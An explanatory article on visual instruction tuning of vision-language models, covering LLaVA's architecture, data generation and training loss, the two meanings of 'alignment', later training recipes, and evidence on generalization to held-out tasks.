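# Instruction tuning of vision-language models and alignment with human intent

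## What is a vision-language model, and what does it mean for one to follow human intent?

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that takes images and text as input and produces text. A user can give it a photograph and ask a question about it, or give it a scanned form and ask it to list the names on it. Visual instruction tuning is one of the training methods behind this behaviour. Developers take a model that already connects pictures with words and train it further on instructions about images, each paired with a good answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Visual Instruction Tuning* and used it to build LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant). Their stated aim was an assistant that follows instructions "aligned with human intent".

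Older computer vision models could not respond to a user's intent because engineers fixed each model's task when they designed it. *Visual Instruction Tuning towards General-Purpose Multimodal Model*, a survey by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), explains that a detection model typically outputs box coordinates in a set format, while a segmentation model outputs a mask of set dimensions, and neither can do the other's job. If the task is instead given as a sentence alongside the image, one model can in principle handle any task that someone can put into words. This also introduces a new kind of error, because the model can misunderstand the sentence.

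Some writers use "vision-language model" more broadly. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) defines it as a function from visual and textual inputs to some output, which may be text, a class label or a retrieval score. CLIP, which scores how well a caption matches an image, fits that definition. But CLIP doesn't generate text, so the question of whether it follows instructions hardly arises. The narrower sense, a model that generates text, is the useful one here.

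### The three parts

Most vision-language models join an existing image model to an existing language model. Bordes, Pang and colleagues (2024) recommend this approach in *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* for developers with limited computing resources, who then need to train only the mapping between the two models. They also warn that the combined model inherits the language model's biases and its tendency to make things up.

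The image encoder turns pixels into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A common design cuts the picture into square patches and computes a vector for each one, taking the other patches into account. With patches of 14 by 14 pixels, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels yields 256 patches. The encoder then outputs 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, one for each patch and one for the image as a whole. LLaVA uses an encoder of this type from CLIP.

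A language model cannot use these vectors directly, because it has only processed vectors that stand for pieces of text, so the connector translates them. In LLaVA, the connector is a single matrix W. If Z is the encoder's output, the backbone receives H = W·Z, a sequence of vectors each the same length as its word vectors, and processes them as if they were extra words. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a larger connector called the Q-Former, a network of 188 million parameters that condenses the 257 vectors into 32. This bottleneck is meant to pass on the visual information most relevant to text and drop the rest.

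In that design, the Q-Former condenses the image before the model processes the user's question, so it may discard details that rarely matter for captions but that the user asks about. *InstructBLIP* (2023) made the condensing step depend on the instruction. In its ablation (a test that removes one component at a time), results fell significantly on every dataset without this change.

The last part is the backbone LLM, the pre-trained language model that writes the answer. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

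p(answer | image, instruction) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | image, instruction, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters so that this product becomes large for the answers in the training data.

### Captions first, instructions second

The formula is the same whether developers train on captions or on instructions. What changes is the text that the model learns to reproduce.

In pre-training on captions, the model is trained to produce a description of the image. Li and colleagues pre-trained BLIP-2 on 129 million captioned images and kept the backbone LLM frozen, meaning its parameters did not change. LLaVA's first training phase uses 595,000 image-caption pairs, each with a randomly chosen request to describe the image briefly. These requests are instructions in a sense, but they all ask for the same thing and the right answer is always the caption, so a model could ignore them completely and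 do just as well on this data.

Fine-tuning on instructions removes that option. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a photograph of people loading luggage into a car is paired with a question about the type of vehicle, a request for a detailed description, and a question about the challenges these people face. The same image has three different correct responses, and only the instruction determines which one the user wants. LLaVA's second training phase uses 158,000 examples of this kind.

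### The man with the ironing board

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It shows a man ironing clothes at a board attached to a yellow taxi in city traffic, and the question is "What is unusual about this image?"

BLIP-2 answered "a man is sitting on the back of a yellow cab". OpenFlamingo, which like BLIP-2 had no instruction tuning on images, answered "The man is drying his clothes on the hood of his car." LLaVA replied that the unusual aspect was a man ironing clothes on the back of a minivan or van, and explained that people normally iron somewhere stationary and safe. Liu and colleagues conclude that the other two models describe the scene, while LLaVA does what the user asked.

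The contrast is real, and it is a good picture of the problem that instruction tuning is meant to solve. As evidence it is weaker than it looks:

- Drying one's clothes on the hood of a car *is* unusual. OpenFlamingo's sentence reads quite well as an answer to the question from a model that got the picture wrong. BLIP-2's caption-like reply is the better case of describing instead of answering, but it also misses the ironing. Neither reply separates a failure to follow the instruction from a failure to recognise what is in the image.
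- Li and colleagues present BLIP-2 as a model that can follow instructions. One of its backbones, FlanT5, had already gone through instruction tuning on text. For question answering they also wrap the question in a template ("Question: … Answer:"), and the choice of template may change what the model writes. The gap between the two models is probably one of degree.
- LLaVA's own answers contain doubtful details. In a fresh conversation about the same photograph it turned the minivan into a yellow SUV and put a portable ladder in the man's hands.

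Later papers reused the photograph, which helps show how differently people judge the same kind of answer. The tutorial notes *Large Multimodal Models* (2023) add a reply from MiniGPT-4, another instruction-tuned model, which does address the question but identifies the oddity as a person standing on the back of a taxi. Liu and colleagues praise LLaVA's reply for being more comprehensive than GPT-4's single sentence. *InstructBLIP*, using a different example, criticises LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 for long answers and claims that its model "directly addresses the user's intent" by adjusting the length of its response. Both papers appeal to what the user wants but disagree about what that is, and neither asked users.

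### Two meanings of "alignment"

Part of the confusion comes from the word "alignment", which has two meanings in this literature.

Modality alignment means making image features and text features correspond inside the model. Li and colleagues use "alignment" in this sense when they call "cross-modal alignment" the key to combining a frozen image encoder with a frozen language model. Liu and colleagues use it the same way in "Pre-training for Feature Alignment", their name for the phase that trains LLaVA on captions.

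Intent alignment means making the model do what its user wants. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) use "aligned" in this sense in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. InstructGPT is a text-only language model trained with human demonstrations and rankings. They write that large language models that produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text "are not aligned with their users".

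Vision-language ability and instruction following can exist separately. CLIP is trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors, and it cannot take instructions. InstructGPT follows instructions but has no image input. The two abilities are harder to separate within a single vision-language model, but one can still fail while the other works. A model may represent an ironing board accurately but write a caption when the user asked for a count, or it may interpret the request correctly but mention a ladder that isn't in the image.

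Bordes and colleagues move from one meaning of "alignment" to the other within about a page. In their section "Improving alignment", they first describe instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (training against a model of human preferences) as ways to bring outputs closer to the responses people want. A page later, they explain that because good instruction data are scarce, models such as LLaVA "may misalign the vision and language modalities and generate hallucinated outputs". They then describe a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback meant to address this by improving "multimodal alignment".

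That sentence goes from a shortage of instruction data to a claim about modalities. It assumes, without saying so, that hallucinations (statements about an image that the image does not support) come from a poor match between image features and text features. Some probably do, but a backbone LLM can also add a fire hydrant to a street scene because street scenes in its training text often have one, even if the image features are good. Bordes and colleagues also warn elsewhere about hallucinations inherited from the language model. So a drop in hallucinations after a new training step doesn't show which kind of alignment improved. Claims that instruction tuning "improves alignment" need the same scrutiny.

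### What counts as intent

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2021), is the only work about alignment among those that Liu and colleagues cite for "aligned with human intent". It is an odd fit for that phrase because Askell and colleagues call an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, which covers far more than following instructions and sometimes requires refusing them. In an appendix, they define alignment more abstractly as the degree of overlap between the way two agents rank different outcomes. They acknowledge that this leaves a lot undecided, including whose ranking counts and whether it should reflect what people prefer or what is good for them.

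In the same appendix, Askell and colleagues considered a fourth criterion, "handleable", which is much closer to Liu and colleagues' phrase. A handleable assistant responds to feedback and carries out instructions in the way humans intended. Askell and colleagues left the criterion off their main list, but thought it a good candidate for anyone who wants to watch for assistants that do not do what people ask.

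Ouyang and colleagues want models to act in accordance with the user's intentions, both explicit and implicit. Explicit intentions are stated in the instruction, while implicit ones are those a user would hardly think to write down, such as that the answer be true and not be biased, toxic or otherwise harmful. They concede that the definition of alignment has been "a vague and confusing topic", and in practice they define it through the guidance they gave to the contractors who judged the model's answers. Under that guidance, for example, a helpful answer addresses the question that users "meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it", does not ramble, and asks for clarification when an instruction is too confusing.

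This notion of intent is easier to use than "human values", and it applies to images with little change. The main addition is that truthfulness now includes accuracy about the image.

### Three levels of adherence

Ouyang and colleagues' contractors ticked separate boxes for whether an answer failed at the correct task and whether it satisfied the constraints in the instruction. Together with the implicit intentions, that gives three levels at which a model can succeed or fail:

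1. It does the task that the user requested.
2. It meets the explicit constraints, such as length or format.
3. It serves what the user wants but did not say.

Instruction adherence, in the strict sense, covers the first two levels, while intent alignment covers all three. The second level is not rare. Of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used to train their model of human preferences, 26.3% contained an explicit constraint other than a safety constraint.

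The taxi photograph can illustrate all of them. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA's successor LLaVA-1.5, pairs the photograph with the request "Is this unusual? Please explain briefly with a short sentence." Here are four hypothetical answers.

| Answer | Requested task | Explicit constraint | Unstated wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A yellow taxi is on a city street." | Fails | Meets | Fails: no use to the user |
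| A correct explanation that runs to two paragraphs | Meets | Fails | Meets: true and informative |
| "Yes, a man is ironing clothes on the roof of a bus." | Meets | Meets | Fails: false |
| "Yes, a man is ironing clothes at a board attached to a taxi." | Meets | Meets | Meets |

LLaVA-1.5's actual answer was that it is unusual to see a man ironing while standing on the back of a moving car. This gives a judgement and a reason in one sentence, so it meets the first two levels. Whether it meets the third depends on the word "moving". *Generative Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) prints several later models' answers to the same photograph, and one describes the vehicle as moving while another describes it as parked. A still image may not show which is right, and a careful person would have left the word out.

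When asked to explain in detail, LLaVA-1.5 wrote a full paragraph that mentioned a suitcase and a handbag and suggested that the man might be travelling. If the bags are not in the photograph, this answer follows the instruction but misleads the user.

The cause of a failure at the third level is hard to identify from the failure alone. The false answer about the bus could come from a weak image encoder, a connector that lost the detail, or a backbone LLM that filled a gap with something plausible, and each would need a different fix.

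The third level is also the hardest to measure. Anyone can check the first two against the words of the instruction, and the truth of an answer against the picture, but someone has to guess the rest. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had not written most of the prompts and may have misread what the users wanted. The annotations mark the intent as unclear for 7.9% of the test prompts. Someone who asks what is unusual about a man ironing on a taxi may want to get the joke or to report a hazard, and the photograph does not help much in telling which.

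## How is a vision-language model tuned on instructions?

A vision-language model can learn what users want only indirectly, from example answers, so developers must first get such answers written. For LLaVA, Liu and colleagues found an inexpensive way to produce them and paired it with a two-stage training procedure. Developers of open models still use versions of both, with far more data.

### Writing answers about unseen pictures

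Liu and colleagues had plenty of captioned photographs but very few instructions about photographs paired with good answers. They could have put a request such as "Describe the image concisely" before every caption at almost no cost, but they judged that the results would lack variety and in-depth reasoning. Paying people to write examples would have been slow, and it is hard to specify what they should write. The team instead used a text-only version of GPT-4 to write the examples.

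GPT-4 could not process the photographs, so Liu and colleagues gave it the images' captions and labelled object boxes as text. The photographs came from COCO, a public collection that already included these boxes and several captions for each image. Each box is written as a word and four numbers. For example, "person: [0.681, 0.242, 0.774, 0.694]" gives the left, top, right and bottom edges of a person as fractions of the picture's width and height.

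In the prompt for conversations, they told GPT-4 that it was "seeing a single image" and should answer accordingly. They asked for varied questions about the objects, their number, their positions and what people were doing, and ruled out any question that one could not answer confidently from the image. A few hand-designed examples showed GPT-4 what to produce. It then wrote 158,000 examples about roughly 80,000 photographs:

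- 58,000 conversations, in which a person asks several questions about the photograph
- 23,000 detailed descriptions, each in response to one of 16 phrasings of the same request
- 77,000 reasoning examples, which go beyond what is visible, such as the question about the challenges that people face as they load luggage into a car

The luggage photograph also shows how this method goes wrong. Its list of boxes includes a backpack at [0.755, 0.413, 0.846, 0.692] and a suitcase at [0.758, 0.413, 0.845, 0.69]. The boxes are nearly identical, so they almost certainly mark one bag with two labels. GPT-4's description mentions two backpacks and two suitcases, with one of each on the right side of the car. Anyone looking at the photograph would probably have noticed the duplicate, but GPT-4 had no way to check and confidently described the extra bag.

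### What the loss counts

Each example becomes one long sequence: the image vectors from the connector, the instruction, the example answer and a stop token, which marks the end of the answer. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the answer's probability. The logarithm turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum:

loss = −∑ᵢ ln p(xᵢ | image, instruction, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, which is a sum over only the answer and the stop token. The sum leaves out the instruction because the user supplies it, so the model doesn't need to learn to write it. It also leaves out the image vectors because they are not words in the vocabulary, so the model can't predict them. Both still affect the loss, because every probability in the sum depends on them. In a conversation with several questions, the sum includes every answer, and the probability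 of each answer also depends on the earlier questions and answers.

The sum includes the stop token because the model has to learn when to end its answer. Without this training, it might give a correct reply and then keep writing, perhaps by inventing the user's next question.

Suppose the instruction is "How many people are there?" and the example answer is "Three people." That makes four tokens, counting the full stop and the stop token. The probabilities here are invented for illustration:

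| Token | Probability | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| people | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| full stop | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| stop token | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Whole answer | 0.09 | 2.41 |

The joint probability is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.09, and −ln 0.09 is about 2.41. More than half of the loss comes from the stop token. The model is fairly good at counting the people, but three times out of four it would keep generating text afterwards. If training raised the probability of stopping to 0.5, the joint probability would double to 0.18 and the loss would fall to about 1.71.

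Visual instruction tuning can serve a user's intent only as well as the example answers do, because the loss measures only how likely the model is to produce those answers. It has no term for whether an answer is true or would satisfy a user. If the example includes a bag that does not exist, a model that repeats the mistake gets a lower loss than one that counts correctly. If the example answer is "Three people.", the loss does not reward "I can see three people", which might serve the user just as well.

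The loss also determines how much a long answer counts compared with a short one. In a plain sum over tokens, a 400-token description contributes 100 times as many terms as a 4-token reply. In *InternVL3.5*, a report on a family of open models, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) give each token a weight proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of tokens in its example that count toward the loss. The long description then has 10 times the weight of the short reply. This weighting is meant to avoid a bias toward longer or shorter responses, which matters because users often care about length.

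### Connector first, then the backbone

LLaVA's training starts with the 595,000 captioned images that Liu and colleagues selected from the CC3M collection. They skipped noun phrases that appeared fewer than three times and took at most 100 captions for each very common phrase, so the set would cover many concepts without growing too large. They then froze the image encoder and the backbone LLM and trained only the connector's matrix W.

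"Visual Instruction Tuning" compares this stage to training a visual tokenizer for the frozen language model. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and the projection matrix W does a similar job for images. This stage took less than four hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

The order matters because an untrained W produces vectors the backbone cannot use. If the backbone were trained together with W from the start, its parameters would fit noise, and it might lose some of what it learned from text. Liu and colleagues give a similar reason for the caption stage and report that skipping it lowered the score on a science test by about five percentage points.

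In the second stage, they trained W and the backbone together on the 158,000 instruction examples, keeping the image encoder frozen. They made three passes over the data in under ten hours, with a learning rate (the size of each parameter change) a hundred times smaller than in the caption stage. The whole procedure takes no more than a day on a single machine, which is probably a major reason for its popularity.

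Liu and colleagues chose Vicuna as LLaVA's backbone because they considered it the best publicly available model at following text instructions. The second stage of tuning therefore only had to extend this ability to images, which is much easier with 158,000 examples than teaching instruction following from scratch.

Freezing the image encoder has a cost. If the encoder loses a detail, such as small print on a label, no instruction example can bring it back. Later developers made different choices about which parts to train:

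- The Qwen team at Alibaba trained the connector and the backbone in *Qwen-VL* (2023), as in LLaVA. In *Qwen2-VL* (2024) it trained only the backbone during instruction tuning, after pre-training on 1.4 trillion tokens.
- *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024), the report on InternVL 2.5, describes instruction tuning of the entire model, including the image encoder.
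- *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), on small models for use on devices, describes a compromise for one of its tuning stages. All three parts train, but the connector has the highest learning rate and the image encoder the lowest.

These projects also differ in their data, backbones and length of pre-training, so comparing their final scores would not show which choice is best.

### Where the examples come from

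GPT-4's examples for LLaVA are one kind of instruction data. *Vision-Language Instruction Tuning* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2023) lists 52 early datasets, ranging from about 2,000 to 3.3 billion examples. For 28 datasets, a language model generated the examples from a few seeds. For 14, researchers adapted existing annotations, and the other 10 combine both methods. The list has no separate category for examples that people wrote from scratch.

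Researchers had already collected large sets of images labelled with questions and answers, captions or bounding boxes. Putting an instruction in front of each label turns these into a large training set at low cost. In many of these sets, people looked at the image before answering, which is an advantage over answers that a text-only model generates from captions.

The labels can still be wrong, as with the bag that has two labels, where GPT-4's text repeated the mistake in the annotation. Generated data can inherit the errors of labelled data and add new ones.

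Many labelled datasets have answers of one or two words because these are easy to score automatically. A model trained on many such answers may reply in one word when the user wants an explanation, so LLaVA-1.5's developers added prompts that specify the answer format. The instructions can also be repetitive. LLaVA's caption stage, for example, uses 11 phrasings of a single request.

Some questions can be answered without the picture. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter that removes such mathematics problems from the training data for the variants that reason at length before answering. The Qwen team gave the problems to a language model without the images and discarded every one it solved. Without this filter, training would reward a model for ignoring the picture, even though its answers would look good.

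Instruction examples written by a model are cheap and fluent, and they cover more kinds of request than most labelled datasets. Their errors depend partly on the input given to the teacher (the model that writes them). A teacher that works from captions and bounding boxes can invent details, and it can't write questions about anything the captions and boxes leave out, such as the writing on a sign. *Qwen-VL* reports that model-written dialogues were often limited to understanding the content of a single image. The Qwen team added dialogues about the location of objects and about several images at once, partly through manual annotation.

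The teacher models that write training examples can now take the image as input. *VisionPsy-Nano* used Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model, to write new examples for the kinds of question that its own model got wrong. A teacher that sees the image has to guess much less, but it can still misread a chart, and the student model trained on its examples will then learn the mistake. The student also learns the teacher's tendencies, including how much it writes in answer to a simple question.

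Examples that people write should in principle be the closest to human intent, because a person can look at the picture and think about what someone would want to know. They are also the most expensive. In LLaVA's data collection, people contributed only a small set of hand-designed seed examples.

Even these seeds have problems. The prompt rules out questions that one cannot answer confidently, yet one seed asks whether a skier is doing cross-country or downhill skiing. The answer says it is impossible to tell, then calls cross-country more likely, partly because of a trail sign. Another seed asks what a snowy street suggests about the winter, and the answer takes four paragraphs, going on to emergency access, traffic and power lines.

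GPT-4's prompt for writing the conversations included examples like these. They may partly explain LLaVA's long answers, although GPT-4 could easily have been verbose without them. People who write examples probably disagree about how long or cautious a good answer should be, so a model trained on examples from a small group learns that group's preferences.

Developers now combine these sources and filter them. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen team used reward models, models trained to score answers, to rate the examples for correctness, completeness, clarity and helpfulness. Filtering this way brings a judgement about what is useful to a person into supervised fine-tuning through the choice of data, without changing the loss.

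The Qwen team also filtered out questions whose answers could not be easily verified. This makes the data more accurate, but it probably also removes some of the open-ended requests for advice or opinion that people make in practice.

### Recipes in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the original recipe. *Byte Language Models* (2026), which compares language models that read raw bytes with models that read word pieces, adds image input to both kinds using what it calls "the standard LLaVA recipe". This recipe trains the connector alone, then trains the connector and the backbone together, and keeps the image encoder frozen. A simple, well-known procedure suits the paper because its purpose is to compare the language models.

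Projects that aim for the best possible model add much more training between the connector stage and instruction tuning. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), a fully open successor to LLaVA, keeps the short connector stage on 558,000 image-text pairs. All parts of the model then train on 85 million captioned images, and then on instructions. The instruction data consist of 22 million examples from the project and about 24 million from FineVision, a public collection. The total is nearly 300 times as many examples as LLaVA had. The developers report a training budget of $16,000.

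Wang and colleagues skip the separate connector stage for InternVL3.5 and train all parameters from the start of multimodal pre-training. Qwen3-VL keeps the connector stage but uses 67 billion tokens for it, far more than LLaVA did.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | Instruction tuning | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (2023), from Liu and colleagues | Connector alone: 595,000 captions | 158,000 examples | None |
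| InternVL3.5 (2025), from Wang and colleagues | All parts: 116 million samples | 56 million samples | Reinforcement learning |
| *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* | Connector alone: 558,000 pairs; all parts: 85 million captions | About 46 million examples | None at first release |
| Qwen3-VL (2025), from the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* | Connector alone: 67 billion tokens; all parts: about 2.1 trillion | About 1.2 million samples | Distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs), then reinforcement learning |

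Qwen3-VL's pre-training data already includes visual question answering, instruction data for agents and more than 60 million school and undergraduate exercises, so the model is trained extensively on answering questions before the stage called supervised fine-tuning begins. That stage uses about a fiftieth as much instruction data as InternVL3.5's, but the comparison is misleading because it leaves out this earlier training.

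Other recipes also mix the stages. *VIVAS* (2026) puts 600 billion tokens of varied multimodal instructions in what it calls pre-training, after 1.8 trillion tokens that include captions, vision tasks and text. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026), which extends LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 to long videos, adds instruction examples alongside 3.4 million video captions in the second of four stages and keeps the instruction examples in the mixture until the end.

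The boundary can move this easily because the loss is the same in every stage. Even in pre-training, Wang and colleagues compute the loss on conversation samples only over the response tokens, and their fine-tuning stage differs mainly in using higher-quality conversations.

Many of the fine-tuning examples contain no image. Text-only examples make up a third of Qwen3-VL's fine-tuning data and a little over a fifth of InternVL3.5's. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a first fine-tuning stage with nine text samples for every multimodal one, to give the model a strong basis in logic and language. The examples also cover a wider range of subjects than in 2023. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a model for scientific work, lists conversation, safety, code, tool use and long multi-step tasks in the stage that turns the pre-trained model into "a controllable assistant".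 These models may therefore learn some of how to follow instructions about images from text-only examples.

Developers fill gaps in the training data as they find them. For *AMALIA-VL* (2026), a model for European Portuguese, the developers began with open datasets and generated examples of behaviours that these lacked. They also tried to avoid tasks that appear in only one language, since the model might then fail to perform them in another.

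Instruction-tuning mixtures can include data that is several years old. *LoopVL* (2026) describes fine-tuning on 16.81 billion tokens, about 77% from LLaVA-OneVision-1.5's instruction set and 3.3% from the mixture that LLaVA-1.5 used in 2023. Reinforcement learning then adds only 6 million tokens. New models continue to learn any uncorrected errors in the older sets.

Mixing the stages also makes it harder to measure what instruction tuning contributes. Researchers can measure this in LLaVA by training it with and without the 158,000 examples, because its only other training on images uses captions. If they left out Qwen3-VL's last 1.2 million samples, the model would still have trained on millions of questions about pictures, so the comparison would understate the effect of training on instructions.

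## Why can an instruction-tuned model do tasks it was not trained on?

No training set covers everything that people might ask about a picture. LLaVA's 158,000 examples fall into three broad kinds, but a user may want a recipe, a translated menu or an explanation of a joke. If a model could only repeat the tasks in its training data, instruction tuning would do little for intent alignment. Researchers test whether a model can do more by using held-out tasks, which are tasks or datasets that they keep out of training. Instruction tuning improves performance on many of these. How impressive the improvement is depends on how much the held-out tasks differ from the training tasks, and researchers still disagree about its cause.

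### Held-out tasks in text

The idea comes from text-only language models. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a Google language model with 137 billion parameters on 62 text datasets. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that state the task as an instruction, such as a request to translate a sentence into French. They called the resulting model FLAN.

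"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" sorted its datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, and counted a task as new only if the model had not trained on any dataset in the same cluster. The model tested on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) was trained on the other clusters, except for the paraphrase datasets, which were too similar. Each cluster tested therefore needed its own model.

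FLAN beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, on 20 of 25 datasets with no solved examples in either model's prompt. That count uses FLAN's best template for each dataset, chosen on separate development data. Comparing FLAN with its own starting model is more informative because only the tuning differs. Tuning helped on most datasets, but on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks (coreference means working out what a word such as "she" refers to). Many of these tasks amount to finishing a sentence, which a language model is already trained to do, so the instruction adds little.

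In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), Sanh, Webson and colleagues trained T0, a much smaller model with 11 billion parameters. They held four types of task out of training at once: natural language inference, coreference, sentence completion, and choosing the right sense of a word. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 datasets for these tasks. The comparison probably favours GPT-3, because T0's score is the median over many prompt wordings and GPT-3's comes from one. When Sanh and colleagues tried ten wordings with GPT-3 on one inference dataset, nine gave results close to guessing.

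Both groups also varied the training:

- **More kinds of task.** Wei and colleagues went from one training cluster to seven. The average score on held-out clusters rose with every addition except sentiment analysis, and showed no sign of levelling off.
- **More wordings.** Sanh and colleagues went from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7. The median score rose on 8 of 11 datasets and the spread between wordings shrank on 7. Wei and colleagues had found that extra templates made almost no difference.
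- **Model size.** In Wei and colleagues' experiment, tuning *lowered* held-out scores for models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. T0's recipe helped even at 3 billion.

Sanh and colleagues suggest that T0's different pre-training and more varied prompts could explain why their results differ from FLAN's. Whatever the reason, there is no fixed model size below which instruction tuning stops working.

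### MultiInstruct and the wording of requests

Xu, Shen and Huang (2022) applied instruction tuning to images in *MultiInstruct*, a few months before LLaVA. They collected 34 existing tasks and derived 28 more from them, for example by turning "write a caption for this region" into "choose the right caption". Each of the 62 tasks has five expert-written instructions. They tuned OFA, a model that represents images, text and box coordinates as tokens, and tested it on nine held-out tasks.

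One of these, Grounded VQA, requires the model to answer by marking a region of the image. OFA scored zero before tuning because it never produced the tokens that stand for a region. After tuning, its accuracy averaged 47.2% across the five wordings of the instruction.

Xu and colleagues also introduced a measure of how much a model's score depends on wording:

sensitivity = average over tasks of (σ / μ)

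Here μ is the mean score across the five instructions for a task, and σ is the standard deviation. On visual entailment, which asks whether a picture supports a sentence, the untuned model had a mean of 41.86 and a standard deviation of 10.99, so σ/μ was 0.26. After tuning, the mean was 55.06 and the standard deviation was 0.76, so σ/μ was 0.014.

Training with five instructions per task instead of one cut average sensitivity from 24.62% to 10.45% and raised the overall score from 42.81 to 47.82. This is relevant to intent because users phrase the same request in many ways, and the answer shouldn't depend on the wording.

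However, sensitivity compares only total scores, so a model could answer the same question differently under two wordings and still have a sensitivity of zero. A consistently bad model also gets a low sensitivity. One version of OFA, tuned on text-only instructions, averaged 5.40 on questions about text in images, but its ratio of standard deviation to mean was only 0.04. Averaging over tasks also hides large differences between them. On Grounded VQA, the tuned model's standard deviation was 23.08, almost half its mean.

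*EmoVIT* (2024), a study of emotion recognition, applied the sensitivity measure to later models, using two wordings on three datasets. InstructBLIP was more sensitive to wording than BLIP-2, which has no visual instruction tuning. Two wordings on one kind of task are weak evidence, but they suggest that instruction tuning does not always make a model robust to rephrasing.

### InstructBLIP against BLIP-2

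*InstructBLIP* is the most useful early test for vision-language models because it starts from BLIP-2 and keeps its image encoder and backbone LLM. It uses 26 datasets in 11 categories, 13 for training and 13 for testing. The training data excludes four entire categories: visual reasoning, questions about videos, conversations about images, and image classification.

InstructBLIP also gives the words of the instruction to its connector, the Q-Former, which starts from a fixed set of trainable vectors called queries. Self-attention layers mix information between the queries and these words, and the queries then collect image features. The Q-Former can therefore extract different features from a photograph for a question about a number plate than for a question about the weather.

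Comparing InstructBLIP with BLIP-2 thus mixes two changes, the tuning and the new connector. The ablation makes it possible to separate them. These are the scores with FlanT5-XL as the backbone:

| Held-out dataset | BLIP-2 | Tuned, Q-Former without instruction | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA (scene questions) | 44.0 | 45.9 | 48.4 |
| ScienceQA | 54.9 | 63.4 | 70.4 |
| IconQA (diagrams) | 45.5 | 45.8 | 50.0 |
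| VizWiz (questions from blind people) | 29.8 | 25.1 | 32.7 |
| iVQA (video questions) | 40.4 | 47.5 | 53.1 |

Instruction tuning without the new connector brought large gains on ScienceQA and iVQA, almost none on IconQA, and a loss on VizWiz. The rest of the improvement depends on the connector. With Vicuna-7B, tuning without the new connector beat BLIP-2 on all five datasets, so the loss on VizWiz does not occur with every backbone.

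A smaller change was to balance the training sets, which differ greatly in size. The developers sampled each with a probability proportional to the square root of its size, so a dataset with 800,000 examples appears about 9 times as often as one with 9,000, rather than 89 times as often with simple mixing. They also adjusted a few weights by hand. Without the balancing, scores on these datasets fell by at most 4.4 points, and one rose slightly.

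InstructBLIP's developers claim the best results to date on all 13 held-out datasets, but their own table shows BLIP-2 ahead on VSR, which asks whether a statement about the positions of objects is true. With the larger FlanT5-XXL backbone, BLIP-2 scored 68.2 and InstructBLIP scored 65.6, the highest score of any InstructBLIP version.

### Instructions, or just many tasks?

Wei and colleagues tested whether training on many datasets helps a model even without instructions. They trained some versions of their model on bare inputs and outputs, and others on inputs preceded only by the names of the task and dataset. Both kinds did much worse on held-out tasks than FLAN, which was trained with instructions.

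*InstructBLIP* reports the same comparison with images. On the datasets used in training, plain multitask training and instruction tuning gave similar scores. On the held-out datasets, instruction tuning clearly improved scores, while the multitask models did no better than the original BLIP-2. The paper concludes that instruction tuning is the key to generalization.

This comparison is a little unfair to multitask training. A model trained on bare inputs first receives an instruction during the test, so it may do badly because the input is unfamiliar. The version with names partly avoids this problem, since the developers also tested it with names.

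Xu and colleagues had a similar baseline for MultiInstruct, which used task names in both training and testing. They conclude that the gains come mainly from the instructions. Their scores give a more mixed picture:

| Held-out task | OFA before tuning | Tuned with task names | Tuned with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense VQA | 0.4 | 29.0 | 31.2 |
| Visual entailment | 41.9 | 55.7 | 55.1 |
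| Disaster type classification | 9.6 | 62.7 | 56.0 |
| Visual text extraction | 17.6 | 36.3 | 62.4 |
| Grounded VQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.2 |

The scores before tuning and with instructions are averages over five wordings. Text extraction uses ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text, and the other rows show accuracy.

For commonsense questions, entailment and disaster classification, task names alone produce nearly all of the gain that full instructions do, or a larger one. Full instructions make a large difference for text extraction and Grounded VQA. This is plausible, because "disaster type classification" is already a short instruction, while it is hard to tell from "grounded VQA" that the answer should be given as coordinates.

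Multitask training did not improve BLIP-2's results on held-out datasets, probably because BLIP-2 started out much stronger than OFA. Its FlanT5 backbone could already follow text instructions, and it answered many of the test questions reasonably well. OFA often failed to produce the right kind of answer, so almost any training on varied tasks helped.

### Adding tasks

In *Vision-Flan*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2024) tripled the number of tasks to 187. The tasks come from academic datasets and include reading signs, answering questions about radiology scans, identifying aircraft manufacturers and naming the artist of a painting. Annotators wrote an instruction for each task. When the team invented a new task from existing labels, they solved 20 examples by hand and kept the task only if their answers matched the labels. They took up to 10,000 examples per task, 1.66 million in total.

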